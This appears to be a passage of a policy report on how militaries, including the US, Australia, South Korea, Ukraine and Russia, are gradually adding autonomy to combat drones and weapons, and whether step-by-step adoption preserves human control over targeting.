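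These pilots were on the loop for flying the aircraft but not for attacks. They were unusually well placed to supervise because they could see out of the cockpit, feel what the aircraft was doing and take over at once. A combat drone has no cockpit, so the next stage loses the onboard pilot who made these flights acceptable. The flights are also hard to treat as a single test record. Developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the last flight tested a rather different program from the first.

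The X-62A, carrying an infrared sensor pod, has since intercepted a T-38 jet trainer acting as an enemy aircraft, according to a headline published with Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). If the AI used the pod to find the trainer, it no longer depended on the perfect information that Heron's agent had in 2020.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters, carrying extra sensors and missiles. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Testing of the YFQ-42A paused in 2026 after one crashed, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026).

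The Air Force ordered both types into production on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Neither type had yet fired a missile. The Air Force said that both met its rigorous mission requirements, but it did not publish its criteria. Anduril said that its first production aircraft would support testing and validation before entering service. But the Air Force has already bought a fleet, which gives it a strong incentive to judge the remaining tests successful.

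In July the YFQ-44A fired its first missile, a radar-guided air-to-air AIM-120. According to Anduril, quoted in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the company's software took in a target's track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft launched the missile. The target existed only as data, so the test could show that the order reached the aircraft and that the missile left it safely, but not that anyone could tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner. On 30 November the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A had launched the same kind of missile, this time from an internal weapons bay.

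The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator. In the same statement, General Dale White says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

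Both can be true if a pilot chooses a particular aircraft as the target and the software handles the position, timing and launch, which is roughly what happened in July. They would conflict if the parameters were an area and a type of target, as in version 3 of the patrol drones. The statement does not define "parameters", so whether they conflict depends largely on what future pilots may enter.

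Much of that will depend on software that the Air Force has not yet chosen. It buys the aircraft and their autonomy software separately, and picked Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to compete over two six-month rounds to supply the software. It plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, but can license software from any of six companies over six years. A squadron's existing aircraft could therefore behave differently after a change of supplier.

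Military Times reports one explicit condition. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company "provides a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". This is a sensible way to avoid buying software that pilots dislike, but it could also reward companies for removing human decision points, because pilots who are busy flying a fighter may well prefer software that prompts them less often. The condition also applies to payment, not to giving the software more authority.

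Breaking Defense noted that CCA were still experimental in 2023 and so did not fall under the senior review in Directive 3000.09. They are now in production, but the Air Force describes them as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from the review as long as they have no mode in which the software selects targets.

*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that both types were due to take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise, in December 2026. The Air Force wants more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, and Rogoway reports a plan for at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force is still working out how pilots will control them from the cockpit. Testing this seems more important than another missile launch, because a fighter pilot has less attention to spare than an operator at a desk. Funding cuts may also slow the programme. The House Armed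 Services Committee voted in June to cut nearly $137 million from CCA research and development, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

### Australia's Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian branch developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for a similar role and demonstrated a strike in parts. In the first demonstration, two MQ-28s flew in formation under the direction of an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft. They had to find, locate, track and target a representative enemy without firing. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 missile at a target drone. A crewed F/A-18F fighter supplied the targeting data and an E-7A provided command and control, according to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). The missile successfully engaged the drone, Trevithick reports, so this was a harder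 test of the weapon than the American shot at a digital target.

Boeing's programme director said the company had deliberately split the functions to show that crewed and uncrewed aircraft could cover a whole mission between them. The split also kept people involved in the decision, since crews supplied both the targeting data and the command. But the two demonstrations together do not show what would happen if one MQ-28 performed every function itself. A tracking error matters more when the same software then aims the missile without a crew checking the track first.

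In the third step, a test reported on 1 December 2026, an MQ-28 took off and flew to a release position autonomously, then dropped a small guided bomb on a designated ground target. A Boeing operator at the ground control station authorised the engagement, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

A company employee can properly give that authorisation on a test range, but this limits what the test can show about human control. The person who approved the drop probably knew the aircraft very well, had one target that others had already chosen, and faced no risk of killing anyone. An air force crew in a war would have none of these advantages. A Boeing executive called the test proof that such aircraft can adapt "while keeping humans firmly in control". The test did prove that the aircraft waited for an order,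 which is necessary for control but is the easiest part to demonstrate.

Orders placed by December 2025 put Australia's air force on course to have ten operational MQ-28s by 2028, and the country's defence industry minister wants at least three uncrewed platforms for every crewed combat aircraft. The MQ-28 also took part in Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise, in 2026. Australia could use exercises with ordinary crews to learn whether the approval step works under pressure, for instance by giving an operator a target they ought to refuse.

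### South Korea's three stages

South Korea has been the most open about its plans to increase autonomy. In its 2023 Defence Innovation 4.0 plan, the defence ministry said unmanned systems would move from remote control to semi-autonomy and then to autonomy. The country has reason to hurry because its low birth rate is shrinking the pool of conscripts who guard the border with North Korea.

If a military announces its planned stages of autonomy, legislators and the public can object before it reaches the last one. But announcing them also makes the last stage look like the natural endpoint, so a force that stops at semi-autonomy appears to have fallen behind its plan, even if it decided that it had gone far enough.

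The labels describe whole systems, so they don't specify which functions are autonomous. A "semi-autonomous" vehicle might drive itself and leave all shooting to a soldier, or it might pick out targets for the soldier to approve. The same problem arises with the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea developed for the border in the 2000s. It could detect and track people by itself, but accounts have differed over whether it could also fire without a soldier's approval, and the label "semi-autonomous" would fit either case.

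South Korea also hosted the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding document calling for appropriate human involvement. Like the American standard, the document lets each government decide what is appropriate. The definitions of the three stages do not specify who would authorise weapon release at each one or what evidence would justify moving to the next.

### Replicator

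In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Pentagon's Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles.

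The Pentagon's Replicator programme bought several kinds of system, including the Switchblade 600 and the Altius, so it did not hand one particular function to software across all of them. The Pentagon also paid for software to let groups of drones work together. Replicator's published goal was to field thousands of systems by a deadline. This goal gives officials a reason to choose technology that is ready, but also to judge technology ready when it may not be.

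Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands by August 2025, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over its work. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked to raise the group's budget from $225 million to about $55 billion. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its policy was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited lessons from the conflict with Iran and said different autonomous weapons carry different levels of risk.

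Congress may never provide most of the money. The administration put the request in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but by early December that route no longer appeared viable, according to Defense Daily.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

While these programmes continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the offices that run them. By early July 2026 he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, and launched Project Agincourt to prepare for it. Its leaders are Owen West, who is on leave from his job as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had led the development of unmanned systems.

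Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November:

- By 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December: confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers over buying and personnel.
- By 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander.
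- By 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, when the command can begin limited work.

Sources disagree on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise the creation of a command. The National Law Review says that the president may create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the proposed budget and buying powers may require legislation. The November memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

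The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line but weaker buying powers. The House has no matching provision, and the head of its armed services committee has signalled that the Pentagon's effort may run into difficulty. If Congress refuses, the reorganisation would probably continue with a smaller command and borrowed powers, because the portfolio manager's office is already at work.

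### Writing the requirement, running the test and promoting the result

Armed forces usually keep some separation between the people who write requirements, those who test a system and those who want units to adopt it. The reorganisation brings these jobs closer together. According to the National Law Review, the portfolio manager coordinates requirements with the services, recommends investments, handles development testing and reports on adoption. A joint task force for autonomous warfare handles operational testing along with training and deployment. The Senate's version of the command would also have authority over operational testing.

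The department has a reasonable case for this. Hegseth argued that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants to join buying with operations so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can learn from each other quickly. If a crew finds that its drone's detector fails in fog, an engineer working with them can start on a correction that day. If buying and operations are separate, the report might pass through several offices before anyone changes the requirement or the contract. Hegseth also wants the change to outlast him, and said it must be "anchored in military command structures", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

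Suppose the requirement for version 3 of the patrol drones allows the software to mistake 0.1% of harmless vehicles for launchers, but in a trial it mistakes 1%. An independent tester would report a failure, and someone else would have to correct the software or openly accept the risk. An office that sets the requirement, runs the trial and decides on fielding could instead relax the requirement to 1%, repeat the trial on an emptier road or call the result good enough for limited fielding. Any of these could be the right decision, since 0.1% may have been unrealistic. But if the office is judged by how many systems units adopt, nobody involved gains from insisting that the drones failed.

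Congress created the Pentagon's independent operational test office in 1983 partly because it did not want developers to judge their own weapons. The office could still provide an outside view, but if it loses two-thirds of its budget, as the Pentagon proposed in 2026, it could not do so for many systems at once. A simpler protection would be to set the requirement before each trial and have someone outside the command sign the report. Engineers could still work beside crews every day, since the tester would need to be independent only when judging the result.

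Supporters in the Senate want the command to get the latest systems into every service. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that it would instead act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems", according to Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*. His concern is mainly waste, but a command that promotes these systems would also find it hard to recommend less autonomy after a string of near misses.

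Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, would prefer an agency, modelled on the Missile Defense Agency, that develops systems and hands them to the services. He thinks it would be a very bad idea for the command to take over all drone operations, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. Under his model, the services could refuse a system they distrusted, which would be a check even if the agency still did its own testing.

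That check weakens when the services have their own deadlines. On 1 October, the acting secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. Competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems grow under Project Agincourt. These provide evidence about a system but don't set a threshold it must meet. A drone could win a competition by hitting the most targets, even if no one counted how many of them it should not have hit.

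### The programmes compared

| Programme | Function delegated | Human decision point kept | Published promotion criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Manoeuvring and simulated gunfire | None during a fight | None found; the stated aim was to increase trust |
| X-62A | Manoeuvring against a crewed aircraft, without live weapons | A safety pilot aboard can switch the AI off | None found |
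| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Flight and the steps of a missile launch | An operator decides on weapon release | None found for autonomy; the full software fee depends on useful combat capability |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | Flight, positioning and, in a separate demonstration, finding and tracking a target | An operator authorised the bomb release; a crewed aircraft commanded the missile test | None found; the target is ten operational aircraft by 2028 |
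| South Korea's staged plan | Unspecified functions, in three stages ending in autonomy | Not specified for each stage | None found |
| Replicator | Varies, from pursuit of a chosen target to coordination within a group | Officials promised human control without specifying a step | None found for autonomy; the goal was thousands of systems within two years |
| Project Agincourt | Varies by system | Not specified | Competitions, exercises and combat performance, with no threshold found |

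## Adding autonomy during the war in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia added autonomy to drones they used in combat every day, mainly because radio links kept failing. A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, by watching live video from its camera. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many of these drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

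The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most. Jammers may protect the target, and hills, trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Satellite links can fail then too. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that a steep dive sometimes cuts the connection between the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, and its Starlink terminal, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

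At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres to its target. A lorry at 40 km/h travels 200 metres in that time, so a drone that loses contact with its pilot and holds its last course will probably miss. Software that can follow the lorry solves this problem.

Another solution to jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which Russia was the first to do on a large scale. The enemy cannot jam the cable, but it limits range and can snag. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that a drone without a link also does not reveal the position of its pilot, and that pilots have become prime targets. Jamming explains why both armies automated the end of an attack, but their experiments with software that picks the target owe more to the wish to protect pilots and strike farther away.

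### Four steps from steady flight to target selection

| Step | What the software does | Human decision that remains | When the person makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Keeps the drone level and on course | Every decision about the target | Up to impact, while the link works |
| Lock-on | Follows the target the pilot selected | Choice of target | About 18 seconds before impact from 500 metres, or 72 seconds from two kilometres |
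| Re-acquisition | Searches for a target it has lost and resumes the attack | Choice of the original target | Before the software lost it |
| Selection in an area | Finds and attacks an object of a listed type | Area, time and target types | Before launch, perhaps more than an hour before impact |

The times assume a speed of 100 km/h. Stabilised flight does not shift any decision about whom to attack from the operator to the machine, even in drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps.

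Lock-on is now routine on both sides. Machine vision lets a drone store the image of a target and follow the target as it moves, but in mid-2025 such drones still needed people to distinguish targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

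Software increasingly suggests the target as well. OSINTukraine (2025), citing the German newspaper Bild, describes videos from Ukraine's Azov corps in which potential targets appear in green boxes and already recognised ones in purple. The box turns red once the operator approves an attack. TAF Industries, which makes the Kolibri drone, says its software highlights targets that a pilot might otherwise miss (UA.News, *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*). The operator is still in the loop, but a busy one may look only at the targets the software has marked.

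Locking on from farther away protects an attack against more jamming but gives the pilot a worse picture of the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the maximum lock-on distance at two kilometres. In a 1,280-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 30-degree field of view, a six-metre lorry seen from the side is about 29 pixels long at 500 metres and seven at two kilometres. A pilot might be able to tell a military lorry from a civilian one at 500 metres but could hardly do so at two kilometres.

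Re-acquisition lets software that has locked on to a target search for it again after smoke or a tree hides it. The software then has to identify which object is the original target. If two lorries drive into a wood and one comes out, the system may attack a lorry that nobody selected. An operator called Mex told The Gaze, a Ukrainian outlet, that he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and the system will home in once it detects the target. Unless he has already seen that particular vehicle, he has mainly chosen where the system will look for a target.

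The same technique raises fewer problems in the air. Ukraine has tested an interceptor that attacks Shaheds, the long-range drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, and few civilian objects in a wartime sky resemble a Shahed. An operator picks an incoming drone and orders the strike, and the interceptor flies to it, identifies it and locks on. Ukraine's defence minister said this automates 95% of the process, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Hromadske. The remaining 5% includes the operator's decision to attack.

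Ukraine also had 12 automatic turrets with AI-controlled machine guns by October 2026, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). They belong in the same category as Phalanx and the other defences that nations have long accepted, although bullets fired at a drone over a town can land in the town.

### Has Ukraine taken the last step?

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to places near Russian airbases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected the targets. People had selected the airbases in advance, and bombers parked on a military runway are among the easiest targets to identify.

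It is harder to establish how much control operators keep over the Hornet. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a BBC report in which Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Zhluktenko instead describes an operator on a satellite link and a target lock that holds if the link breaks. The drone may have both modes, as Anduril's Altius does. But Zhluktenko is in a drone regiment, and that account should count for more as evidence of ordinary practice than an outside expert's description of what the drone can do.

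The clearest statement comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026. In an interview in Kramer (2026), *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes in occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it. Fedorov would have known about such a test, but he also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. He did not say how many strikes there were or what the drones hit.

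Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) goes further and says that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. That may be right, but the article names no drone or strike, and journalists often use similar words for lock-on, in which an operator chooses the target.

### The hit rates and who reports them

The Fourth Law says its module costs $150 or more, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and multiplies hit rates by two to five. The company sells the module, so the fivefold figure may be too high. A fivefold rise is possible only if at most one in five drones hit their targets without the module.

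The module would be worth buying even if the company were greatly exaggerating its benefit. It costs 20% of a drone's price, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a fifth, for example from 30% to 36%. If the improvement is as large as the company claims, a unit can see it within a few weeks and has little reason to wait for an independent study.

All of the first ten test launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde. However, ten hits in ten launches are compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%.

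Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, says it aims to spread this guidance as widely as possible. The ministry gives neither the starting number nor the number of misses, so the increase could have come from flying ten times as many of these drones, without any change in the share that hit.

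The same announcement describes the best public test of the technology. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed. A system that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. The scenario, as the ministry describes it, also included no civilian vehicles, so a drone that attacked any vehicle could have passed.

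More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, the state's online weapons market lists 46 AI products, and the armed forces use more than 70 types of system with AI and machine vision against enemy targets, according to LB.ua. Dozens of units fly The Fourth Law's drone. These figures do not show what share of Ukraine's drones have such functions. Fedorov's often repeated figure of 95% does not show this either, because it covers all drones, including those a pilot flies to impact. It is also given sometimes as a share of strikes and sometimes as a share of Russian casualties at the front.

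### Buying what worked last month

Ukraine's developers can change their software quickly because they use small models that run on cheap chips. CSIS reports that companies train these models on video from their own battlefield operations or from social media. Military authorities also select relevant material from the defence ministry's larger collection and let companies train on it inside a protected military environment. A company can therefore learn about a new kind of camouflage without removing secret video from that environment.

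But the video is a biased sample. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, the recording ends when the software takes over. The company then has footage of the approach but not of the impact, unless a second drone filmed it. It can use this footage to make the lock more reliable, but it will rarely find out that a locked drone drifted onto the wrong vehicle.

Ukrainian units also earn "e-points" for successful strikes and exchange them for equipment on the state's online market. Each point is worth about $242, and units that use the upgraded AI drones earn extra points, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with links to the state. The bonus speeds up adoption, but it also makes adoption weaker evidence that the drones are good, since a crew may choose one for the points. Fedorov says that as minister he raised the share of the weapons budget spent on drones and other technological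 weapons from 60% to 90%.

The software changes quickly, and new releases do not seem to go through anything like the Pentagon's two senior reviews before they are used. The TFL-1 reached the front after one unit saw a demonstration and ordered a batch. Two brigades tried the Kolibri's new module in combat before it went on sale, and the interceptor went from prototype to battlefield use in under a year. The first large test with a single scenario and clear criteria took place in September 2026, when more than 70 types of AI system were already in use. It led to recommendations for purchase, and the ministry's announcement does not mention any repeat test after retraining.

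The judgment of the units that buy and fly the drones mostly replaces the approval gate. In some ways these units are stricter than a committee. Their lives can depend on the weapon, so they will soon abandon a module that loses its target in fog. But they are poorly placed to notice harm to other people. A crew that sends a drone towards a road far behind the front may never learn that it hit a civilian lorry, in which case the next unit that buys the software won't know either.

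### What Ukrainian officials say about the human decision

The defence ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". In LB.ua's English version of the pledge, a human makes "the decision to employ it", where "it" could mean the strike or the AI. The difference may come only from translation. A pledge about the strike would require a person to choose what to attack, whereas a pledge about the use of AI would allow a person to switch on a drone that then chooses its own target. RBC-Ukraine reports that troops will decide for each mission whether to use automatic guidance, which fits either reading.

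Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told The Telegraph that the key factor for now is still a person who makes the decisions and directly controls the aircraft, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. In the same interview he warned about the future, saying "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion," as quoted in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. His warning deserves attention because a commander whose forces depend on drones has no obvious reason to exaggerate their dangers, but he gave it as an opinion and did not report particular failures.

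President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, replied that people have worried about destructive tools since the invention of fire, and that a human decides how to use them. But he told NPR that this kind of software can let a drone choose a target autonomously, in which case the human decides how to use the tool before launch.

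Fedorov, the most open about where he thinks the steps lead, expects remote piloting to give way to autonomous systems that attack targets, and then to autonomous drones that fight each other. Generals who opposed him called his ideas fanciful or naive. They reportedly objected that machines could not yet replace infantry. Better machines would remove that objection, which was not about whether people should keep the decision to kill.

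### The Army of Robots

Fedorov had been defence minister for six months when Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. On 26 September, at a technology conference in Lviv, Fedorov launched the Army of Robots, a private initiative to develop machines for the front line. It is modelled on the Army of Drones, which he started in 2022 while in government.

Fedorov calls Army of Robots an ecosystem rather than a company. His team plans to invest in defence firms, start its own projects, test products with the military and expand whatever works in battle. Army of Robots builds on an investment fund whose first lead investor is Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026). The robots would carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, hold positions and strike targets. Fedorov wants the first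 models to be cheap, roughly human-shaped machines costing $10,000 to $20,000 each, and says the army needs tens of thousands, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (2026).

*Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, in The Indian Express, reports that he has set two deadlines. A humanoid robot should kill an enemy soldier within six months, and robots should take an enemy position without infantry within twelve. Both goals could be met whether a soldier controls the robots remotely or the robots select their own targets.

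The initiative's publicity is no clearer. Its website calls for "full autonomy", while the launch video says that "people control the systems from a safe distance", as NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026) reports. Fedorov may mean that the robots will walk and carry loads autonomously while people control the shooting. If so, he could easily make that clear, and the first killing by a robot would be a much less alarming milestone because a person would have controlled the weapon.

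Ukraine's existing ground robots mostly do safer work. The defence ministry counted more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, each of which may have spared a driver or a stretcher party. This is a strong argument for using robots, but it only indirectly supports arming them and does not support letting them choose targets. Soldiers still have to occupy the ground after an assault by robots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* adds that poor radio links already limit wheeled and tracked machines and would be a greater problem for one that has to balance on two legs. Developers would then have the same reason as drone makers to let the machine make more decisions itself.

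### Russian drones and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia has used computer vision in several weapons, but finding an AI computer in a wreck does not prove that the weapon chose its own target. In June 2025 a Ukrainian specialist found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in a Shahed. That drone also had a camera and a radio modem that let an operator steer it from up to 150 kilometres away, according to *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025). Ukrainian intelligence has found Jetson computers in other Russian weapons, including the V2U. United24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence experts only believe that the computer in a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, allows target recognition and guidance.

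The evidence is better for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators sent about six small Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died. Officials first reported two deaths and nine injuries, according to Outlook India.

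Ukrainian investigators found Jetson computers and cameras in the wreckage but no antennas to connect them to a pilot. The memory was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code listing its targets, such as propane tanks. Reporters from The New York Times saw debris from two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

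The missing antennas are fairly strong evidence against a remote pilot. The public depends on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them for information about the code. These sources are on one side of the war, and no outside laboratory seems to have published its own analysis. Self-targeting is therefore well supported in this case, but not independently verified.

People also made the decision that put civilians at risk. They chose a petrol station in a city as the target and trained the software to look for propane tanks. The software chose at most which object at the station to hit, and then the drone missed. A pilot following the same orders might have killed the same people. But a pilot with a working camera link might also have seen them and turned away, which nobody could do with this drone.

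Russia seems to be adding AI to more weapons despite such misses. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and wanted to add AI to its growing output of drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. He said automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

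### Small steps and uncounted errors

The case for lock-on is strong. The pilot has just seen and chosen the target, the software acts on that choice for only seconds, and without lock-on a drone that has lost its link may crash into something else. Even if the hit rates reported by makers are too high, lock-on probably wastes fewer drones and may spare some bystanders. It is a small step in autonomy, and combat results are a fair way to judge it.

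Those results provide little evidence about target selection in an area, just as the patrol drones' record in version 1 provided little evidence about version 3. The step to selection in an area changes the human decision far more than the other three steps do, although it looks small because the same airframe, camera and computer can do both jobs.

The risk to civilians increases with distance from the front. Either army can kill anyone who moves in a zone more than 18 miles wide near the front, and few civilians still drive there. Mex says that his drone's model recognises cars, lorries and motorcycles. In that zone, such a vehicle is quite likely to be military. On a supply road 100 miles back, it could belong to a farmer or a delivery driver. A good record at the front would be a poor reason to use the same software on that road, unless developers had also tested it on civilian traffic.

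Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army seems to have publicly withdrawn an autonomous function because of wrong hits. Some reversals could have gone unreported, since a Ukrainian unit can leave automatic guidance off for a mission without telling anyone, and Ukraine may have kept its Crimean drone out of mass production partly because of errors. Neither country appears to publish how often its guided drones hit the wrong object or how many civilians they have killed.

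Investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia partly because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. If Russia starts encrypting them, investigators may no longer be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

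## Does gradual adoption preserve control or normalise delegation?

Both armies in Ukraine went from stabilised flight to lock-on without publishing any standard for the next step. A supporter of gradual adoption could point out that most pilots still choose their targets. A critic could reply that both armies could now let drones choose by changing a software setting, and that nobody had a clear occasion to object. Even if they agree on the facts, they may disagree about where gradual adoption tends to lead.

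People who think that gradual adoption preserves human control make four claims:

- Small steps produce evidence about one function before a force hands over the next.
- People can fit their trust to how the system has performed.
- Errors stay contained, because forces start with few systems in few places.
- A force can go back a step if something goes wrong.

People who think that it makes delegation normal make four different ones:

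- Officials compare each step with the last one and lose sight of the original standard.
- A good record makes everyone check less.
- The staff and skills for the older method disappear.
- Rivals' progress makes going back too costly.

### How small steps could preserve control

Engineers learn more when they change one thing at a time. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, mostly about software development. One of them, a consultant on underwater robots, had a customer who wanted to start an entire autonomous mission with one button. The consultant thought engineers would have to break the project into 250 testable parts.

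But parts that work alone can fail together, and 250 parts make 31,125 pairs. A force also learns little about the next step from evidence about the one it has just taken. The patrol drones' record in version 1, for example, left version 3 almost untested. Supporters can answer that a force can test the next function in advance, for example by shadow running. That is a good answer, but the evidence then comes from a deliberate test rather than from months of successful use.

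The claim about trust has some support, since the West Point cadets relied more on advice that researchers described as well tested. But operators base their trust on the errors they see, and they see very few from a good system. Commanders could plant false targets to make errors visible. They could also limit a system's authority to what their checks can support. Bosch and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI in software development, where too much authority for the available checks creates danger and too little creates needless friction. They offer the rule as a hypothesis to test, and it may not hold for weapons. It does account for a force that trusts a machine too little, which a simple warning against autonomy would miss.

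Fielding a small number of drones limits the effect of errors only until more are fielded, because every drone with the same software has the same faults. Suppose 2,000 operators each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a new decoy for a launcher. About 20 of them will make the mistake. If 2,000 drones instead share one model with a 1% chance of misclassifying the decoy, the average number of errors is still 20, but usually no drone makes the error, and one time in a hundred all 2,000 do.

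A force can reduce this risk by installing each release on 100 drones first. This catches faults that appear in ordinary use, but it is less effective at revealing weaknesses an enemy could exploit, because the enemy has good reason to wait until the whole fleet has the new software.

Software changes are easy to reverse, but a commander who withdraws an autonomous function will be held responsible for whatever the enemy does next, unless the army has already set the conditions for withdrawing it.

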